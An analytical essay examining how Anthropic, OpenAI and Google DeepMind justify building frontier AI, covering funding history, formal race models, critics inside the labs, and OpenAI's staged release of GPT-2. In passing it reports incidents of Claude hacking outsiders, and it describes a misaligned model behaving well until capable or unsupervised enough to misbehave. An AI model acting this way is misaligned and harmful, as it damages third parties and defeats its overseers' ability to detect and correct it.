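# Commercial Success and Safety in the Public Strategies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

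## The case for building a technology one considers dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Leaders of all three have warned that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control, but all three companies build and sell it. They defend this by arguing that a company's commercial success and its contribution to safety can reinforce each other (the "convergence argument").

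Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game developer, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house group, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founders included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. A group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021.

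The later companies were partly reactions to the earlier ones. When the interviewer in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) suggested that Musk and Altman had joined forces because they feared a Google monopoly after it bought DeepMind, Hassabis did not dispute it and spoke of butterfly effects.

### Four premises

None of the three has published the argument as a list, but their founding documents support this reconstruction:

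1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one careful company builds it.
2. Much of the research that could make it safe needs the strongest models.
3. Those models cost so much that a lab needs large revenues, outside investors or a rich parent.
4. A careful company at the front can learn from its own systems, pay for safety research and influence how others behave.

The conclusion is that people who worry about the technology do more good by competing than by staying out. It also requires the premise that these gains outweigh the harm of adding another fast competitor.

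Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. The computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more computation and data. Extrapolating from these trends, Anthropic thought that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected.

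OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made a slightly different claim, that stopping the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) forever was neither possible nor desirable. By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Besides forecasting that a permanent stop is impossible, OpenAI is making a value judgement, which would be a reason to build AGI even if everybody could agree to stop. The word "forever" leaves the question of speed open, and OpenAI itself wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures. So the first premise, even if true, shows that someone will build the technology eventually, but not that anyone has to build it at the present pace.

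The second premise concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Anthropic explained the difficulty through chess: a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, and a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. It then gave four reasons for working on the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
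- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could prove it.

OpenAI likewise reported that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

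These are decent reasons, though *Core views* also contains some evidence against them. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, so that it could study those traits safely. It also reported progress on small language models in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes. And researchers who need access to a strong model don't necessarily need to own it. Anthropic answered this last point by arguing that somebody has to apply new safety research to real systems quickly, which takes an organisation that has large models and puts safety first.

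### Who pays

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It expected to need "substantial resources". A year later, in *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) put the need at billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers. To raise the money, it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any return above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

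OpenAI did face financial pressure. As Fortune (2019) explained that July, many rival labs belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time, while Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his commitment. Microsoft had just agreed to invest $1 billion. In October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019).

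OpenAI has since departed from part of its 2019 announcement. It wrote then that it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. Altman later told employees, in a letter that OpenAI published, that the founders had not contemplated products, a business model or a need for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI (2025) still quoted the cutting-edge claim in a letter to California's attorney general defending its corporate restructuring.

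Oddly, the body of *Core views*, Anthropic's founding statement, makes no argument based on revenue. It notes that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had room to grow, but does not say where Anthropic's share of the money would come from.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind was the first of the three companies to have trouble funding its work. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that in its early days the company had raised a couple of million dollars and the founders took no salary. He said the money was running out while their game-playing system went months without winning a point at Pong.

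Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million in 2014. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, and he told Fortune that he knew DeepMind was in some ways underselling itself. He cared about the mission and expected Google's computing power to speed it up. His reasoning still looked sound in 2023, when, by his account, even Google lacked the computing power for two frontier projects and had to merge its two AI groups.

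Google's money also relieved some of the financial pressure on DeepMind. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasted Google's cash flow with OpenAI's projected loss of $14 billion for 2026. Asked whether he felt pressed to earn money through advertising, Hassabis said he felt no "immediate pressure" to make knee-jerk decisions.

The founders reportedly wanted safety conditions as well. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on the day of the deal that Google was creating an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, had pressed Google hardest for it, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which covers Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The Guardian then repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016,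 when Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was internal and that its business was confidential.

Andreas Kirsch, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a less flattering chronology, quoted in the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He says the board met once, informally, in 2015, and then lapsed. Google adopted principles excluding weapons and surveillance in 2018, dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a Pentagon contract in 2026. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed. Kirsch also quotes him as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures", though Hassabis had reportedly made such a structure a condition of the sale. All of this is second-hand, and the exact terms of 2014 remain uncertain, but there is no public evidence that the board ever constrained anything.

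### Release, example and science

The companies emphasize different parts of the fourth premise. OpenAI stresses public release, and its policy of releasing successively stronger systems is known as iterative deployment. It argued in 2023 that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and that developers and society learn by using these systems while the stakes are still low.

Anthropic stresses leading by example, and its motto was "show, don't tell". It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, and it used the first Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. It also promised to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. This idea developed into the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities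 it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its own later in 2023. It hopes these practices will lead to a race to the top, in which one company's higher standard leads its rivals to raise theirs.

Hassabis stresses scientific method and is the least comfortable of the three with the market. He said at Stanford that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best minds criticising one another's work and testing each step. AGI might have come ten years later, but in the meantime the public would have had specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Then chatbots turned language models into a commercial technology. He now describes the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which any lab that skips the slow work of making a system safer gains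 an advantage. The result is a race to the bottom, with each company reducing its safety work to keep up, and he thinks getting out of it will take some form of government involvement.

Hassabis is a willing competitor. He responded to the launch of ChatGPT with "This is war", according to Fortune (2026), whose summary of his February interview says he called commercial success vital to giving AlphaFold away free. Yet *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he told a London audience of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered far more than the commercial race. Together, these remarks suggest that he accepts about half of the convergence argument, since he thinks commerce pays for the science but competition reduces the care taken.

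### An early objection

A month after *Core views* appeared, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak called it "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk in his notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). He found no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself, although all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no explanation of how other labs would respond, and asked why they would pay attention if Anthropic published safety work.

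Matuschak overstated the point a little. Anthropic did write that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety-motivated research must not speed up dangerous deployment. It also suggested that if alignment work makes models more valuable to people, other developers may have a reason to invest in safety. This is an early version of the convergence argument, and it concerns rivals' incentives. But Matuschak was right about Anthropic's own incentives. The company called its position a "balancing act" and did not explain how it would keep its balance once investors and customers were pushing it toward one side.

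Matuschak also quoted a harsher version from "Oliver at Lightcone", the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. Oliver described Anthropic's plan as being the good guys and doing a lot of capabilities research so that it would have a say when AI became really dangerous. He did not think the plan was inherently doomed, but he thought it depended on trusting the leadership, and that without this trust Anthropic was one more competitor in an arms race.

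### How to test a strategic claim

Outsiders can't inspect the leaders' motives, and Matuschak's objection doesn't depend on them, because sincere people can also yield to incentives. Conduct is easier to examine, provided one writes down beforehand what the claim predicts, what would count against it and what a rival explanation would predict. Otherwise any conduct can be made to fit the argument, since speeding up can be explained as staying at the frontier for safety's sake, and slowing down as caution.

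The obvious rival explanation is that these labs are ordinary firms in a fast-moving market. Ordinary firms would also publish safety research and hire alignment researchers, because this helps with recruits, customers and regulators, so such activity does little to distinguish the two explanations. Their predictions differ when safety conflicts with commercial interests. If the convergence argument is right, a lab should keep commercially damaging commitments under pressure, and the damage should shrink over time as customers reward those commitments and rivals adopt them. It would count against the argument if labs loosened their commitments as soon as these constrained them, or if rivals ignored the example. The market explanation predicts that labs will loosen their commitments in this way, and that most changes of plan will favour more releases and more revenue.

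The founding documents already allow a first test of the market explanation. OpenAI moved from "not commercial products" to one of the best-known products in the world, as that explanation predicts. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company later removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit, which is also consistent with the explanation. According to the available accounts, DeepMind's ethics board fits the same pattern. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude counts against the explanation, since the company had something to sell and waited.

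None of these cases is decisive. The 2019 sentence about products was closer to a forecast than a promise, and OpenAI could fairly reply that it had misjudged the cost of computing. Changing a rule that protects the mission, such as a cap on profits or a board's veto, is stronger evidence, because such rules are meant to hold when circumstances change.

Some claims are too vague to test. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, but it offered no unit for either quantity. Claims about influence are hard to test for a different reason, because nobody can observe an industry in which Anthropic never existed. The best available substitute is to look at timing. If a rival adopts a practice soon after one company introduces it, and no new law, public incident or customer demand explains the change equally well, the first company's example probably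 had some effect.

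## Competing at the frontier: influence gained and competition added

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly defended the claim that a careful company influences its industry mainly by being at the frontier. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy had always been to start a race to the top, and that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind such a race were "hugely more effective" when the company exerting them was at the frontier.

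Calvin had listed recent conduct that he found hard to square with caution:

- Anthropic had a team designing its own chips and had made deals for $500 billion of computing.
- It was spending heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research, and Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks.
- The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, had dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about risk.
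- It had been the first lab to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contained nothing binding on a lab's internal use of its models.
- It had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals.
- It had remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" after six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026.
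- It had shared a draft federal bill that would override much state law and, in Calvin's reading, make it very hard for the government to block a model.

Amodei regarded the chips, the computing and the AI-led research as ordinary business that predated his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, and thought they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

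Much of Calvin's list can't show whether a company believes Amodei's theory, because an ordinary firm in a fast-moving market would also buy chips and computing. The remark about second place is more interesting because it turns a claim about being near the front into a claim about being first.

### What a leading position is supposed to buy

Amodei has described the mechanism as a gravitational pull. If a company competes well, or even leads, while behaving safely, it affects what regulators think they can ask for, where talented people want to work and, sometimes, what customers expect. Rivals then have their own reasons to copy it. Presumably a company far behind exerts little pull, since its rivals can attribute its caution to weakness.

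Strong models also supply evidence, as *Core views* had argued, and that evidence can make a warning more credible. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, Amodei wanted to be able to prove it to the government. He didn't think such a warning would be credible yet.

All of this requires a lab to be near the frontier, but it may not require the lab to lead. When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, Anthropic was the smallest, youngest and least well financed of the companies building frontier systems. OpenAI published a safety framework resembling Anthropic's that December. Claude 3, which by some measures outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, did not come out until March 2024. So at least some of the influence Anthropic takes credit for came before its models were the strongest, although it already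 had a frontier model and would have had little chance of being heard on the subject without one.

But a new frontier lab also adds competition. The amount of harm this does depends on where the lab ends up relative to the others, and a fairly simple model shows why.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are short:

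- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Precautions therefore cost speed, one for one.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
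- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − *D*. Winning that way has an expected value of just under *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

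*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, with enmity at its maximum of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a new company enters and cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety halves to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though the leader is as skilled and well-meaning as before. If enmity then falls to 0.5, safety returns to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

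The effect of entry depends on where the entrant ranks. If it ranks behind the existing runner-up, nothing changes, because only the gap between the top two matters. If it takes first place by a margin of more than 0.4, the race becomes safer than it was, even if the entrant cares no more about safety than the others, because it has more room to be careful. Entry is harmful when the entrant is a close second or leads narrowly.

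This is a problem for the claim about influence, since a lab far behind does no harm in the model but also has little influence. A lab close enough to influence the leader is also close enough to make it hurry. The exception is a lab with a wide lead, and this is the best formal argument for wanting to be clearly first. Amodei has applied similar reasoning to countries. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he defended American export controls on chips and said he was still concerned about a race, particularly one in which the United States and China were equally matched.

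The paper gives every team the same level of enmity, *e*, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If the runner-up thinks the leader's victory would be terrible, the leader has to hurry. So a lab that distrusts its rivals makes the race more dangerous while it is in second place. Once it is in front, how careful it can be depends on whether those rivals trust it.

The model also yields a surprising result about information. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Adding teams lowers safety because each one is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk that it adds. Publishing everyone's capability makes matters worse still, since close rivals then know that they are close. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

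| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then raises the danger if skill matters little. If skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many competitors.

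These percentages come from a model of a race with a single finish line, where the first team to cross it takes the whole prize, so they are not forecasts. The convergence argument depends on teams losing customers when they skimp on safety and on one team improving another's habits by example. The model leaves out both effects, since it has no customers and gives teams no way to influence each other's habits by example.

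### Adding customers, imitation and time

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which buyers do value safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the firms money, and more safety training makes them rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

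This result fits the convergence argument. Competition also helps, since it generally pushes the client firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider has to bargain over its fee and captures only part of the value that its safety work creates, so it may invest too little. The analysis also has two large restrictions: its main version has only one provider, so no labs race each other, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that is less likely to embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay for preventing a disaster whose victims are mostly other people.

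*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers who imitate whichever strategy earns more and users who decide how often to check whether a system is safe. In an example with invented numbers, a customer is worth 10 a round to a developer, safety costs 2 a round, no regulator imposes penalties and the relationship can last ten rounds. A user who checks will drop an unsafe product after one round, so the unsafe developer averages 1 a round over the ten rounds, while a safe developer earns 8 a round. If the user never checks and stays for all ten rounds, the unsafe developer earns 10 a round and the safe one still earns 8.

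If users check enough, safe development spreads by imitation. But once nearly all developers are safe, checking looks like a waste of money, so users stop and unsafe development becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues found that safe systems become widely used when a developer loses more in penalties for being unsafe than it saves on safety, and when checking stays cheap enough for users to do it occasionally. Because rivals copy what is profitable, an admired company at the frontier changes their behaviour only if its caution is also profitable for them.

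Another limitation of the 2013 model is that its teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap grows. Both firms race if the risk is low enough, while purely selfish firms hold back if it is high enough. In between, either pattern can sustain itself.

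In this model, risk depends on the more capable firm, so only a pause by the leader reduces it. In the cautious pattern, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety and waits, while the follower keeps advancing until it catches up. Both findings give decent support to Amodei's view that restraint matters most at the front, provided the leader actually waits.

The other finding reverses the 2013 result on information. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In a race where everyone chooses once, a team that learns a rival is close can use that only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When firms can repeatedly observe and respond to each other, a firm that hides its capabilities can abandon restraint and build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Real labs are in the second situation, since they release models every few months and keep stronger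 ones in-house.

Gan (2026) also examined the number of competitors in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, each lab decides how much of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching more capable AI sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but the added danger falls on every lab. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures.

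His general result is that more labs make each lab race harder, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs. He also finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. His model leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, and Tsoy's, which does include a market, leaves out the race. The convergence argument depends on customers, imitation, competing labs and catastrophic risk, and none of these five models combines all four.

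*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little behavioural evidence. Participants played a stylised race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe choice. The participants were not managing a frontier lab, but the result suggests an effect that the simple formula leaves out. A lab that pulls ahead may tempt the labs behind it to be reckless, even if its lead gives it room to be careful.

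### Did competition hasten releases?

The events of 2022 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether holding back a model prevents a race. Anthropic held back its first Claude that summer because, Perrigo reports, Amodei wanted to avoid setting one off. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected the delay had been right but that it wasn't totally clear-cut. Like Hassabis, he saw the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

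Anthropic may have added to the competition even before it released Claude. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees they would have to launch one within weeks. If the report is right, a product that nobody outside Anthropic could use helped to bring forward the release of ChatGPT, which started the boom. The report relies partly on former employees, who are not neutral witnesses, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to launch. Still, it fits the race model well, because in that model developers respond to how close a rival is, whether or not the rival has released anything.

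Google's reaction is better documented. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its product reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. In April, Bloomberg reported that staff who worked on safety and ethics had complained that the company told them not to get in the way of new AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

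The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to rush through a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks before the launch of GPT-4o that May. They had about a week, and one person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that there had been enough time to complete the tests, but that this had not been the best way to do them.

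In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

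OpenAI's explanation could be partly true, because automated tests are faster and a test's length is a poor measure of its quality. But a one-week test would miss the sort of problem found in GPT-4 after two months, unless the automated version had already been designed to detect it. The timing also suggests competition played a part. OpenAI launched GPT-4o two months after Claude 3 had passed OpenAI's best model on some measures, and a day before Google's annual developer conference. No single report establishes much, since most of the sources are anonymous and employees who are unhappy about a launch are the most likely to call a journalist. Together the reports are hard to dismiss, because three newspapers and a news agency described similar pressure at two companies over more than two years, and the companies disputed its effect on safety more than whether they were moving faster.

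### From staying close to going first

Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier changed considerably in this period. In an early interview as chief executive, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models far bigger than other organisations' or stir up excitement about them. He said it should instead do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. *Core views* similarly said that Anthropic kept its capability research unpublished because it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities.

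Amodei's emphasis was already different after ChatGPT. He said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration, and that Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. He said Anthropic did a lot to stay on the frontier once the ecosystem had changed. He had not exactly promised never to push the frontier forward, but anyone who had heard the earlier interview could reasonably have thought he had. Claude 3 then did push it forward by some measures.

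By October 2026, Amodei was describing Anthropic as far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month advantage by holding back its Mythos models, which it had in February and released generally in June. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using Claude to speed up the research for the next Claude.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) recounts this history. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building stronger successors, which then do the same) as desirable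 and not merely acceptable.

Some of this change was surely a sensible response to events rather than drift. Before ChatGPT, a lab that held back might have delayed the race, but afterwards the same restraint would have achieved much less. That explains why Anthropic decided to keep up. It doesn't explain the last step, trying to be first, nearly as well. A company can keep up without leading, and neither of Amodei's early reasons for working on large models (doing safety research and being heard) obviously required a lead of several months. The market explanation easily accounts for the attempt to lead.

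### The critics from inside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. According to TheWrap (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

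Two of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly confirmed much of this. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down.

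In the Calvin exchange, Amodei had classed AI-led research as ordinary business, but Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, named the process it contributes to as the thing he feared most. Such research may be ordinary for a frontier lab, but it is also the part of the business for which the safety case is hardest to make.

Zarkesh is gentler than Coxon, and I think more damaging, because he accepts that his former colleagues mean well.

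He argues that if you believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, the altruistic case for keeping it ahead is strong, and that makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to accept a decision that risked leaving it behind.

He charges Anthropic with speeding up the race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's outputs. He also thinks its hawkish views of China and of its competitors have held back cooperation. He traces all these harms to Anthropic's distrust of everyone else. Because Anthropic uses that distrust to justify its speed, he argues, it has a standing incentive to remain distrustful, as do employees who would otherwise have to doubt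 the value of their own work.

In the terms of the 2013 model, this is an argument that enmity, *e*, is not fixed. A lab whose purpose depends on its rivals being dangerous will tend to overestimate enmity, and high enmity makes a narrow lead so harmful. There was also some evidence by then that the rivals were less different than Anthropic had supposed. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all soon voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down. But voicing support is easy, and a lab that trusted such statements could end up as the only one that slowed.

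The best reply to both critics is that others would have raced anyway, and that a lab needs standing to change how they race. The first point is strong, because OpenAI and Google had the money, staff and motive to race without Anthropic, and in the race model each extra competitor matters less as the field grows. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and all capabilities public, a third team adds about eight percentage points to the chance of disaster, and a sixth adds about two. But these figures are averages over entrants of random skill. An entrant that reaches the top two has a much larger effect, and Anthropic planned to reach the top.

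The second half depends on what Anthropic did with its standing. Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its precedents on transparency and its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, but he still finds its net effect hard to justify. Coxon anticipated the reply by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks showed that people inside a leading lab can call for different conditions and get a hearing. This supports the case for standing, although Coxon got his hearing by leaving.

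The reply that "they would have raced anyway" is therefore stronger for the Anthropic of 2023 than for the Anthropic of 2026. A lab that follows closely behind others can fairly say that they set the pace. The reply is weaker for a lab with a lead of several months, because its rivals are then racing partly to catch its model. Such a lead has to be justified by the time it gives for safety work, the only use that makes a wide lead valuable in both the 2013 model and Fudenberg and Koh's.

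## Releasing models step by step to learn from use

A lead gives a lab time to study a model before anyone else has one like it. OpenAI has long argued that study inside a lab is not enough, and that developers learn much of what they need to know by putting models in front of the public. Its policy of iterative deployment follows a loop:

1. Release a model that is useful and not yet very dangerous.
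2. Watch how people use and misuse it, and where it fails.
3. Correct the model, its safeguards and the tests for its successor.
4. Give the public, governments and other institutions time to adapt.
5. Release a somewhat stronger model and start again.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* explained why OpenAI preferred releasing models step by step to working everything out beforehand. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult. Deploying weaker systems first would also reduce the number of situations in which developers had only one chance to get something right. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race.

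Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had made instead of the model itself. It also warned that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive for later ones, an important caveat because the approach depends on how well those lessons carry over.

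OpenAI sorted the possible failures into misuse by people, misaligned behaviour by the AI and disruption of society. Public release reveals a lot about misuse and disruption. Millions of users will find ways to misuse a chatbot that no testing team would think of, and nobody can observe how a tool changes people's work until people have it. Release reveals much less about a misaligned model that behaves well until it is capable enough, or unsupervised enough, to misbehave.

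### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's first serious attempt at gradual release came in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and publish a much smaller one. It worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right.

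OpenAI followed with a 345-million-parameter version in May and gave partners in AI and security research access to larger ones. By August it had released a 774-million-parameter version to the public, and it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version could still change its plan to publish the largest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

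OpenAI released the full model in November and reported what it had learned:

- In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for a medium one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.
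- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.
- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's caution. Some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

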